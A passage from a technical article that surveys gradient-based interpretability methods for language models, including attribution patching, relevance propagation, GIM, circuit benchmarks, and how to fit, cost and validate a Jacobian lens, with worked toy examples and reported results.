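| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates were no better than random numbers, while RelP's were nearly perfect. Nanda had already warned about using attribution patching on the residual stream, where activations are large and the final normalization is a strongly nonlinear function of them. Linear estimates are also unstable for the effect of GPT-2 Small's first MLP, which acts as an extension of the embedding.

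The gains are smaller for attention outputs, where attribution patching was often already good. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use the attention rule in these tests, so the results provide little evidence on whether to hold attention weights constant. RelP's weakest results were on Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models. One model is not enough to show that the method gets worse with size, but it is a reason not to assume that correlations of 0.95 carry over to larger models.

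Another experiment compared RelP with integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using the features of a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rewrite a state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary). Circuits built from RelP scores recovered about as much of the model's behaviour as those built with ten-step integrated gradients, and RelP needed only a fraction of the computation.

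### Self-repair in attention

Self-repair is a network's tendency to compensate when a researcher removes one of its components. Backup heads are one form, and the change in the normalization divisor after a removal is another. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a third form, which occurs inside a single attention head.

The attention softmax, a standard part of every transformer, can behave like the min(1, *a* + *b*) example. A head computes a score for each earlier position, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the weights on three positions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the positions hold the values 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If we remove the first position's score, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output falls to 0 only if we remove both scores, which moves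 all the weight to the third position.

The gradient vanishes too. For position *j*, the derivative of the head's output with respect to the score is

weight*ⱼ* × (value*ⱼ* − weighted average of all the values).

Here the weighted average is 1, the same as the first two values, so the bracket is 0. The gradient through the attention scores therefore assigns no influence to whatever caused the head to attend to those positions.

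Edin and colleagues call their repair gradient interaction modifications (GIM). It changes only the backward pass, in three ways. It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which evens out the weights. It holds the normalization divisor constant, and it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals together. For example, if the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The weighted average of the values drops from 0.98 to 0.91, so the bracket for the first position grows from 0.02 to 0.09.

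They checked that the problem occurs in real models by removing a head's two largest attention scores, separately and then together. Removing both often changed the head's contribution by more than the sum of the two separate changes. They then tested GIM on seven models with up to 9 billion parameters, mostly by deleting input words in order of their scores and recording how far the model's output fell. On yes/no reading questions with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the average fall was 0.18 for gradient times input, 0.20 for integrated gradients and 0.69 for GIM (higher is better). GIM had the best score for most combinations of model and dataset, though a version of relevance propagation beat it on several. For internal components of the same Llama model, GIM did best in the early layers, while integrated gradients was slightly ahead in the middle and late ones.

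GIM may not work for the reason its designers had in mind. They acknowledge that the temperature affects the backward pass in several ways and that they could not tie the improvement to self-repair. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the temperature change sometimes made the scores worse.

Whether a redundant component deserves credit depends on how importance is defined. Edin and colleagues borrow an example from Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and either shot alone would have been fatal. Removing one bullet would not save the prisoner, yet both soldiers are responsible. Edin and colleagues would give no credit, however, to a backup component that starts working only after another fails, because it contributed nothing to the original run. This definition of importance is reasonable, but it differs from the one activation patching measures.

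### Removing one word or many

The choice of definition helps explain some apparently conflicting results about relevance propagation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared relevance propagation scores with leave-one-out effects, where each effect is the change in the output when one input is removed.

When a rule splits relevance equally between two multiplied signals, the scores depend on the order of multiplication. You and colleagues illustrate this with the product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ for the inputs 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. If the network computes (*x*₁*x*₂)*x*₃, *x*₃ receives 12 and the other two inputs receive 6 each. If it computes *x*₁(*x*₂*x*₃), *x*₁ receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each. The two networks behave identically, and setting any input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both. To test this on something closer to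 a transformer, the researchers trained simplified attention networks without a softmax on images of digits and ran them with both orders of multiplication. The two sets of relevance scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

The softmax causes a further problem, which two sets of rules treat differently. AttnLRP passes relevance back through the attention weights, while CP-LRP holds the weights constant. The two were compared on BERT, an older language model, after it was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. On single sentences, the average correlation with leave-one-out was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, and most of the improvement came from the middle and later layers. On full-length reviews the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Integrated gradients had essentially no correlation with leave-one-out on either dataset.

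You and colleagues got better agreement by cutting the softmax out of the backward pass, while Edin and colleagues got better scores by strengthening the signal through it. They used different models and different tests. Leave-one-out removes a single word, so if another word carries the same information, the correct score is close to 0. Edin and colleagues removed words cumulatively, so a method that gives redundant words a score of 0 does badly because it leaves them in place until late. You and colleagues also ran a cumulative test. On single sentences, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP in that test, reversing the leave-one-out order, but on full reviews CP-LRP did better in both tests.

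Some tests of this kind are flawed. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines two measures that keep each word with a probability equal to its score. A method can do well on them just by giving higher scores overall, because the model then receives more of the input.

### How close the estimates come to real patching

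Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For each combination, they took the five components with the largest true effects, mostly attention heads, and divided their average error by the range of true effects. The resulting error was between 7% and 69%. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it was 20% for both indirect object identification and a task about comparing numbers, and 53% for recalling facts.

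Errors of this size affect rankings less. Zhang and Wang used attribution patching to pick the 20 most important heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2, and their picks included 95% of the heads they got from real patching. But the method can badly misplace individual heads. One head known to detect repeated tokens ranked 7th by its true effect and 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4.

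To find the source of the error, they expanded the effect of a patch δ = *a*′ − *a* to second order:

true effect = ∇*M* · δ + ½ δᵀ*H*δ + a remainder.

*H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, which comes from the patched component's own activation function, and had almost no correlation with it. Some earlier repairs assume that most of the curvature is local, but a correction based on local curvature made the estimates worse than no correction.

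Adding the true second-order term helped in most cases. On Llama 3.1, it cut the error for indirect object identification from 20% to 8%, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps brought it down to 4%. For factual recall, the same five steps only reduced the error from 53% to 49%. Ten-step integrated gradients left an error of 41% on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B. This is surprisingly high, since integrating along each head's own path should converge to the patching effect. The response may change very sharply somewhere along the path, or the gradients and the patches may not have measured exactly the same change.

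Computing the second-order correction takes one forward and two backward passes for each component, while patching that component takes one forward pass. The correction is useful for understanding the error, but someone who only wants the right values for a few suspicious heads can patch them instead.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) correct the estimates by measuring the true effects of some components. They noticed that a few components account for most of the error (four accounted for 80% of it in GPT-2) and that the errors of many components have the same sign on a given prompt. Their method patches a small representative sample, takes the median difference between the true effects and the estimates, and adds it to the estimate for every component that was not patched. It uses the remaining computing time to patch the components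 with the largest estimates. On MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

In Zhang and Wang's comparison, GIM had significantly larger errors than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. For indirect object identification in GPT-2, its error was 55%, against 18% for attribution patching. Zhang and Wang point out that GIM's designers were aiming at a different kind of accuracy. We should expect some disagreement between GIM and single patches, because GIM gives credit to redundant components and single patches don't.

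The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests whether scores are useful for finding a whole circuit, meaning the set of connections that a model needs for a task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, have each method score the connections between a model's heads and MLPs. They then keep only the highest-scoring ones, at ten sizes from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and replace everything else with values from a second prompt. At each size they calculate

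faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(empty)),

where *m* is the gap between two answers' logits and the empty circuit has every connection replaced. A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's gap. The final score is the average distance from 1 across the sizes, so lower is better. The table gives a selection of their results.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 |
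|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too slow |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The version of integrated gradients in the table moves the model's inputs from one prompt to the other in five steps. It was the best method on average, and plain attribution patching was often close behind. Oddly, real patching, which both methods approximate, did much worse than either on Qwen-2.5. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for real patching, since it is so slow. They also note that it measures each connection separately, and the separate effects may not predict the effect of removing thousands of connections at once. In the min(1, *a* + *b*) example,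 patching each input separately would leave both of them out of the circuit. But attribution patching has the same limitation, so redundancy alone cannot explain why it did better than real patching.

None of the methods in the comparison projects states onto the vocabulary, so the benchmark does not directly test whether gradients reveal causal structure that projections miss. The closest method to a projection is information flow routes, which scores a connection by how similar one component's output is to the next one's input, without gradients or interventions. It usually did better than random scores but much worse than the gradient methods on all four tasks in the table. This is some evidence that gradients carry causal information that the geometry of the vectors alone does not.

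*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) later replaced the gradients in two of the benchmark's best methods with RelP's coefficients. It concluded that, on Llama 3.1, RelP works well both for connections between large modules and for finer-grained features.

### Hybrids of gradients and projections

Some methods combine gradients with projection, and their names can be misleading. In *IG-Lens*, Nguyen (2026) wanted to divide the probability of a predicted token among the layers so that the shares add up exactly. Direct logit attribution does this only for logits, because the softmax is not additive.

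Let *f*(*h*) be the probability that the logit lens gives the token for a state *h*. IG-Lens draws a path from a baseline state (the average over the sequence) through the states at a chosen set of layers, and applies integrated gradients to *f* along each stretch. Since the integral of a gradient along a path is the difference between its endpoints, the share of a layer is

*f*(state at this layer) − *f*(state at the previous chosen layer).

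The sum telescopes because every intermediate term is added once and subtracted once, leaving the final probability minus the baseline probability. Nguyen's default version therefore computes no gradients.

In an example with a small Llama model and the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", layer 13 receives 0.75 of the probability of "is". For "capital", layer 12 receives 0.96 and layer 14 receives −0.08, which means the probability in the readout briefly falls at layer 14. Layer 12's share covers everything up to that layer because Nguyen's selection of layers starts there. A different selection would give different shares.

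Despite its name, this is a projection method, so it leaves out whatever later layers do with a state, as Nguyen acknowledges. It also has the logit lens's other weaknesses, including sensitivity to outputs that later layers erase. Nguyen proposes a causal test of whether ablating the layer where a token first becomes readable lowers the token's probability more than ablating other layers does, but has not yet reported results.

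The detached Jacobian, by contrast, really does use gradients of the whole model. A transformer is not linear, so multiplying its ordinary Jacobian by the input embeddings does not give back the output. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, makes the product come out right by detaching parts of the model from the gradient calculation, which means treating them as constants. These are the normalization divisors, the attention weights and the nonlinear factors in the MLPs, much the same quantities that the relevance rules hold constant. With *x*ᵢ for the embedding of the *i*th token and *J*ᵢ⁺ for its detached Jacobian, the final state is

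*y* = *J*₁⁺*x*₁ + *J*₂⁺*x*₂ + … + *J*ₖ⁺*x*ₖ.

The relative error was about one part in a million at standard 32-bit precision. Golden applied the method to six families of open models, including a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The method relies on the linear layers having no added constants, which is true of many recent open models.

Each matrix shows how one token contributed to the prediction. Golden breaks the matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by strength, and converts the output directions to tokens. A few pairs account for most of the matrix. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", a 3-billion-parameter Llama predicts "most", and the strongest output directions decode to candidates such as "most" and "one". In *Dual Path Attribution*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues instead carry the unembedding vector of a chosen token backward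 through a frozen model. One forward and one backward pass give a matching direction at every position in the residual stream.

The detached Jacobian reproduces the output for one input exactly, but it does not predict how the output changes when the input does. In the SiLU example, holding the factor at 0.22 gives the correct output of −0.28. It also implies that raising the input by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.022, when in fact the output would hardly move because the curve is flat there. Golden states that the equation holds only for the input used to compute it, and not for nearby inputs. Replacing "Marin" with another place name would change the attention weights and all the matrices. The detached Jacobian therefore divides up credit for a prediction, and causal claims based on it still need to be tested by intervention. Unlike the Jacobian lens, it must also be recomputed for every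 prompt.

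## Fitting a Jacobian lens

A Jacobian lens has one matrix for each layer. Researchers compute these matrices once, from a collection of ordinary texts, and can then use them on any prompt. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues define the matrix for layer ℓ as

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*).

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at token position *t*. The average runs over texts, source positions *t*, and target positions *t*′ from *t* onward, because the state at *t* cannot influence earlier positions. If each state has *d* numbers, *J* is a *d* × *d* matrix.

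To read a state *h* from that layer, one computes

softmax(W_U norm(*J**h*)).

The lens replaces all the later layers with the matrix *J*, then applies the model's own final steps. If *J* is the identity matrix, then *J**h* = *h* and the formula becomes the logit lens. This is the special case in which the later layers, on average, pass a small change through unchanged.

Each row of W_U *J* is the lens direction for one token. Apart from the normalization, a token's score is the dot product of its lens direction with the state.

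### A toy model with swapped coordinates

Suppose a state has two numbers and the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. The unembedding is the identity, so the first number of the final state is A's score and the second is B's. The later layers swap the two numbers, on every text. Their Jacobian is therefore

| | per unit of the first number | per unit of the second number |
|---|---|---|
| score of A | 0 | 1 |
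| score of B | 1 | 0 |

If the state is (0.2, 0.9) and we ignore normalization, the logit lens gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.9, so its top token is B. The Jacobian lens swaps the two numbers first, so its top token is A, which is also the token the model will output.

The two lenses also assign different directions to A. The logit lens uses (1, 0), the first row of the unembedding. The Jacobian lens uses (0, 1), the first row of W_U *J*. We can test both by removing each direction from the state and running the later layers:

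| State passed to the later layers | Final score of A | Final score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact: (0.2, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Logit-lens direction for A removed: (0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Jacobian-lens direction for A removed: (0.2, 0) | 0 | 0.2 |

Removing the Jacobian-lens direction for A reduces A's score to 0, whereas removing the logit-lens direction for A has no effect on A and eliminates B.

The Jacobian lens is exact here because the later layers apply the same linear map to every text. If they swapped the numbers on half of the texts and left them unchanged on the rest, every entry of *J* would be 0.5. Both tokens would then score 0.55, and A and B would tie on every other prompt too, although the model always outputs one of them.

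### Why the lens averages over texts

A Jacobian computed from a single prompt reflects both a state's general tendency to make the model say a word and how the model uses that state in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many contexts to isolate the general tendency.

In the toy model from the first section, raising the amount of "spider" by 1 on the prompt about legs raises the logit of "spider" by 1 and the logit of "8" by 6. If a state contains 0.5 of "spider" and no "8" yet, a lens fitted to this prompt alone would give "8" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 0.5. It would therefore rank the answer above the intermediate concept.

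If only one text in 100 asks about legs, but the residual stream carries "spider" to the output in all of them, the average effect on "8" drops to 0.06 per unit while the average effect on "spider" stays at 1. The same state now scores 0.03 for "8" and 0.5 for "spider". The averaged lens still shows what the state contains, but no longer shows how the model uses it on this prompt.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that averaging favours directions whose effects are large and vary little across target positions and contexts. They also warn that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) instead computes the exact Jacobian at each state, using three families of open models, and suggests that context-specific information probably hurt the readouts by adding noise.

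### The published algorithm

The formula involves a *d* × *d* matrix for every pair of positions in every text, which would be far too much to compute and store separately. The pseudocode that Gurnee and colleagues published avoids this by letting each backward pass add up many pairs at once:

1. Run the model on a text and keep the states at every layer and position.
2. Pick one coordinate *i* of the target layer's state. Place a gradient of 1 on that coordinate at every position, and run a backward pass.
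3. At each earlier layer and each position *t*, the pass returns the derivative of the *sum* of coordinate *i* over all target positions. Average these derivatives over *t*. The result is row *i* of this text's matrix for that layer.
4. Repeat for all *d* coordinates to fill in the remaining rows.
5. Repeat for all the texts, and average the matrices.

Each backward pass goes through every layer, so it computes one row of the Jacobian for each layer above the earliest one. Target positions before the source position need no special treatment because their derivatives are zero.

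The code in step 3 sums over target positions, while the formula averages over them. The sum is deliberate. Anthropic's reference implementation, *jacobian-lens*, documents it, and Wang and Reid (2026) state in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* that the estimator never divides by the number of targets.

To see how much this matters, take a text with *S* usable positions. It has *S*(*S* + 1)/2 pairs in which the target is at or after the source. An average over pairs divides the total by that number, while the code divides it only by *S*, so

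code's matrix = (*S* + 1)/2 × average over pairs.

Three positions give six pairs, and the code's matrix is twice the average. Wang and Reid use 111 positions of each 128-token text, so the matrix is 56 times the average.

This factor multiplies every entry equally, and the final normalization cancels it, so the ranked list of tokens stays the same. The lens directions become 56 times longer but point the same way. Removing a direction from a state therefore gives the same result, but adding a fixed multiple of one adds a vector 56 times longer. If the texts differ in length, the sum also gives longer texts more weight.

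The formula can also be read as averaging over each source position's targets first and then over the source positions. Source positions near the end of a text have few targets, so this reading gives each of their pairs more weight than pairs from earlier positions. The resulting matrix differs from the code's by more than a scale factor, so someone who reimplements the lens from the formula alone could end up with a different lens.

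### Design choices and their effects

Gurnee and colleagues varied the fitting procedure on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured how often the lens recovered known intermediate concepts and how much ablating the lens directions changed the model's output. The differences were mostly small.

| Choice | Options | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Target layer | Final or penultimate | The final layer sometimes adds noise to readouts; the penultimate layer with a mean recovers slightly more concepts |
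| Attention patterns | Free or frozen | Freezing can increase the effect of ablation |
| Target positions | Current and later, current only, or later only | Broadly similar readouts |
| Averaging | Mean or median | Broadly similar, with the slight advantage for the mean noted above |
| Source positions | All, or without the first several | No meaningful improvement from skipping |
| Number of texts | 1 to 1,000 | Better than the logit and tuned lenses from 10 texts, with modest gains after that |

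**Target layer.** The default lens for Sonnet 4.5 targets the penultimate layer, although the formula and pseudocode use the final layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the final layer mostly calibrates the next-token prediction and carries less meaning.

The target matters much more in looped transformers, which run the same stack of layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) first treated one such model, Ouro, as a single long transformer and used the final state as the target. The lens then showed only punctuation in the first three loops. When the paper used the end of each loop as a target instead, the lens showed meaningful content from the second loop on. The lens had missed this content before because the derivatives vanished on the way to the final state, so an empty readout can come from the choice of target rather than from the layer.

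A small change to a state affects both the information that the attention heads above it copy and the positions they attend to. An ordinary backward pass includes both effects. The frozen variant blocks the gradient through the attention weights, so only the effect on the copied information remains. This variant seems to give somewhat better directions for intervention, but Gurnee and colleagues kept the ordinary version as their default.

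**Target positions.** Restricting the lens to the current position makes it similar to the logit lens, while restricting it to later positions isolates what a state contributes to later text. In tests of recovering intermediate concepts, the versions restricted to the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens, so later positions probably account for most of the Jacobian lens's advantage on those tests. This makes sense for a concept like "spider", which the model may use or mention several words later even when it isn't about to say it.

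Averaging over many later positions has a drawback too, because an effect that raises a token's score at one position and lowers it at the next will largely cancel. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that weight the positions by a wave of a chosen frequency to pick up these alternating effects.

Some texts and positions produce Jacobians far larger than the rest, and one of these can dominate the mean. Gurnee and colleagues tried taking the median of each entry across texts, and considered discarding texts with unusually large Jacobians, but they still use the mean by default.

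The first few positions of a text often have states with very large norms, because attention heads direct surplus attention to them. Leaving these positions out of the fit made little difference on Sonnet 4.5 but a great deal on GPT-2 Small. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* fitted the lens three times and measured how highly it ranked the model's own next token in the early layers. The typical rank improved from 8,320 with no positions skipped to 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32 skipped. The logit lens still did far better, but with an effect this large, a poor result on a small model may partly reflect how many positions the researcher skipped.

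The default fit uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to the model's pretraining data. Gurnee and colleagues tried narrower kinds of text and found no meaningful improvement. According to the *jacobian-lens* documentation, about 100 texts are enough for a usable lens.

A lens can recover concepts while its matrix is still inaccurate, and fitting on more texts continues to improve the matrix. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* fitted lenses to GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, and found that the error in the matrix shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so halving it takes four times as many. The error at layer 4 was about four times as large as at layer 20, so by the same rule layer 4 needs about 16 times as many texts to be equally accurate. A lens fitted on 10 or 25 texts may therefore be adequate in the middle of a model but poor near the start.

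The same analysis tested a correction applied after fitting. On GPT-2 Medium, the uncorrected lens agreed with the model's next-token predictions less well than the logit lens did, because the matrix *J* amplified a few directions about ten times as strongly as the residual stream's own pathway. Adding λ*I* to *J*, where *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number, moves the lens toward the logit lens. At layer 12, the corrected lens scored 0.294, against 0.275 for the logit lens. The result comes from one small model, and the lens is not meant for predicting the next token.

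### What a fit costs

The algorithm runs *n* × *d* backward passes, where *n* is the number of texts and *d* is the model's width. For a model of width 4,096, that is 102,400 passes with 25 texts and about four million with the default of 1,000.

These passes are independent of one another, so a GPU can run several at once on copies of the same text, each with a different coordinate. Researchers can also split the texts among machines and combine the results afterwards, weighting each matrix by its number of texts. The reported times vary widely:

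- On GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, 100 texts took 40 minutes on one modest data-centre GPU. At that rate, 1,000 texts would take nearly seven hours.
- *JLence*, an independent reimplementation for Apple computers, took about 90 seconds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 20 minutes on a 9-billion-parameter one, running on a laptop with a small set of texts.
- Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with 397 billion parameters, took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. That fit used only four texts. The default 1,000 would have taken more than ten days on the same machine.
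- *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* is a fit to a large open model from the company Thinking Machines. It used 250 texts and took 18.6 hours on each of two machines with eight H200s.

The earliest layer of interest determines how long fitting takes, since each backward pass has to reach that layer. In the analysis, a backward pass on GPT-2 Medium took roughly 5 milliseconds per batch of coordinates, plus 9 milliseconds for each layer crossed. Going back to layer 4 therefore takes about 185 milliseconds per batch, compared with 41 for layer 20. Layer 4 also needs 16 times as many texts to reach the same accuracy, so fitting it takes around 70 times as long as fitting layer 20.

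Studying only a few words or a single state takes less computation, because it doesn't require the whole matrix. For a word such as "spider", placing its unembedding row on the target states, in place of a single 1, gives the word's lens direction with one backward pass per text. For a single state *h*, *JLence* estimates *Jh* without any backward passes, by shifting the model's states slightly along *h* in each text and measuring how the final states change.

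Another shortcut estimates the whole matrix from random vectors. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) places a vector *c* of random numbers on the final state, where the published algorithm places a single 1. With two coordinates, the backward pass returns

*g* = *c*₁ × (row 1 of *J*) + *c*₂ × (row 2 of *J*).

Multiplying *g* by *c*₁ gives *c*₁² × (row 1) + *c*₁*c*₂ × (row 2). If the random numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then *c*₁² averages to 1 and *c*₁*c*₂ averages to 0, so averaging over many draws leaves only row 1. Multiplying by *c*₂ recovers row 2 in the same way. *jspace-lenses* used 32 random vectors with 1,000 texts to fit a lens for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, whose width is 4,096. This took 128 times fewer passes than the full algorithm needs for the same number of texts, but the leftover terms add noise, which shrinks only as the number of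 draws grows.

Once fitted, the matrices take little computation to use. On GPT-2 Medium, reading one layer adds about 17% to the computation for each generated token, nearly all of it from scoring the full vocabulary, which the logit lens also does. Checking five layers for a list of 1,000 chosen words adds less than 2%, because one can compute their lens directions in advance.

### Checking a fit

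A faulty implementation can produce a lens that looks fine. The developer of *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* made four mistakes in turn, and every version returned plausible numbers. The errors came to light only through comparison with a lens that someone else had published. They concerned

- the layer: the reference code uses the residual stream *leaving* a layer, not the one entering it
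- the target: the reference lens ended at the penultimate layer, not the last
- the final position of each text, which the reference code leaves out because it has no next token
- the averaging: the reference code averages within each text first and then across texts, while pooling all positions gives long texts extra weight.

A fit whose only error was using the wrong layer still had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published lens, a difference that could easily be mistaken for random variation. By comparison, two correct fits of the same model on separate sets of 25 texts had a similarity of 0.987. Even the lenses of an untrained and a trained model had a similarity of 0.509, because the residual stream contributes an identity matrix to both. Subtracting the identity matrix before comparing them lowered the similarity to 0.008. Software can also cause a mismatch. *From Latent Space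 to Jacobian Space* notes that recent versions of a widely used library return the final state with the normalization already applied.

Several tests catch different kinds of error.

The identity test sets *J* to the identity and compares the readout with a logit lens. The two should match exactly, as they did in *JLence* and in the GPT-2 replication. This checks the normalization and the unembedding, but not the fitted matrix. A related test checks the fitted matrix at the target layer, where the published algorithm must return the identity. An implementation that averages over pairs will instead show 2/(*S* + 1) on the diagonal. *JLence* finds exactly this value, which confirms the factor derived above.

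The **finite-difference test** checks the Jacobian by running the later layers twice, once with a small step ε*v* in a direction *v* added to the states at one layer, and once with −ε*v* added. The difference between the two outputs, divided by 2ε, should equal the Jacobian times *v*. In *JLence*, this estimate and the Jacobian product agreed to within about 2%.

The step must be small enough that the model's curvature doesn't distort the result, but large enough that rounding errors don't swamp the difference between the two outputs. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, at standard 32-bit precision, the discrepancy was 33% for a step of 0.001, 7% for 0.01 and 0.5% for 0.1, so testing only the smallest step would have wrongly suggested a bug. The GPT-2 replication used 64-bit numbers, and its discrepancy was less than one part in a million.

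**Known-answer prompts.** The tests above check the arithmetic, but a lens can pass them and still be of little use, as the GPT-2 replication shows. Prompts with a known intermediate concept are therefore also worth trying, if the model answers them correctly. *jacobian-lens* includes a set of these. One example in its documentation asks for the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", and the intermediate concept to look for is "Italy".

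*J-Space* (2026), an introductory article, tried a version of the spider prompt on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. With the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. *JLence* asked Gemma 2 for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, with "France" just below it, six layers before the logit lens did. A few prompts like these can expose a broken lens, but measuring how reliable a working lens is requires recovery scores over many prompts.

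### Released code and lenses

*jacobian-lens* is available under the Apache 2.0 licence. It fits lenses to open models, applies them, and draws a grid of the top word at each layer and position. Anthropic does not maintain it or optimize it for speed.

Many people can skip the fitting because fitted lenses are already available. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, has an interactive version of the lens, and its *jacobian lens* collection provides matrices made with Anthropic's code. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* covers eight models, from 4 billion to about 280 billion parameters, and pairs each Jacobian lens with an R-lens, a variant that changes the rules of the backward pass. The Olmo collection covers 24 checkpoints from the training of a single model, but includes full matrices only for the final one.

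These lenses are not interchangeable, even when their makers cite the same study. The makers of the eight-model collection describe their recipe as faithful to the paper. They target the penultimate layer, skip four positions and fit on 25 texts. Wang and Reid also follow the original method, but they target the final layer, skip 16 positions and fit on 1,000 texts. Both recipes are reasonable, but a difference between two models' readouts could come from the recipe. Anyone comparing models should therefore first check the target layer, the skipped positions and the number of texts, which the better collections record in each file.

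## What an averaged gradient measures that a regression does not

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both apply one matrix per layer before the model's final steps, but the matrix is computed differently. In the tuned lens, it is trained to predict the model's output from the state as accurately as possible. This is a kind of regression, although it minimizes KL divergence instead of squared error. In the Jacobian lens, the matrix is an average of derivatives and isn't fitted to predict anything. The derivatives describe how the final state would change if the state at one position changed and the states at all other positions in that layer stayed the same.

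In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared the directions that the Jacobian lens and the tuned lens assign to the same tokens in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two lenses' directions were nearly orthogonal in the first third of the model and almost the same in the last few layers, where little computation remains.

### A correlation the model doesn't use

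Let *x* be the amount of "France" in the state at the current position, and let *y* be the amount of "wine" at an earlier position. Later layers copy *y* into the final state, so the score for the token "wine" is simply *y*, and *x* has no effect on it. But texts about France often mention wine. Suppose that both amounts have mean 0 and variance 1, and that

*y* = 0.8*x* + noise,

where the noise is unrelated to *x*. Regressing the score for "wine" on *x* gives a slope of 0.8. The derivative of the score with respect to *x* is 0, because a nudge to *x* leaves *y* where it was.

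When *x* is 2, the regression predicts a score of 1.6 for "wine". This is the correct average for texts with that much "France" in the state, so the regression forecasts the score better than the averaged gradient does. But if a researcher sets *x* to 0, the score does not change, although the regression implies that it will fall by 1.6.

The regression makes this error because *y* is outside the state it uses as input. If *y* were a second number in that state, a regression on both numbers would give a coefficient of 0 for *x* and 1 for *y*, matching the derivatives, even though *x* and *y* were correlated. Missing variables like *y* are normal in a transformer, since attention brings in information from other positions at every layer.

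### Stein's lemma

Under some conditions, the two methods must agree. Stein's lemma applies to a number *x* with a Gaussian distribution and a smooth function *f* that doesn't grow too fast:

average of *f*′(*x*) = Cov(*f*(*x*), *x*) / Var(*x*).

The right-hand side is the slope of the least-squares regression of *f*(*x*) on *x*. The identity follows from integration by parts, which turns the average derivative, ∫*f*′*p*, into −∫*fp*′, where *p* is the density of *x*. For a Gaussian with mean μ, *p*′(*x*) = −*p*(*x*)(*x* − μ)/Var(*x*), and substituting this gives the covariance of *x* and *f*(*x*) divided by the variance of *x*. For vectors, multiplication by the inverse of the covariance matrix replaces the division.

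For example, take *f*(*x*) = *x*³, where *x* has mean 0 and variance 1. The derivative is 3*x*², which averages 3. The regression slope is the average of *x*⁴, which for a Gaussian is also 3. Now suppose *x* is always very close to +1 or −1, with equal probability. The mean and variance are unchanged, so the derivative still averages 3, but the regression line now runs through (−1, −1) and (1, 1), with slope 1.

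Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) applied the lemma to the Jacobian lens in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. They treat the average of the present and future final states as a function *f* of the current state *h*. If *h* is Gaussian, the average Jacobian of *f* equals the best linear predictor of those final states. On this view, the Jacobian lens approximates a regression.

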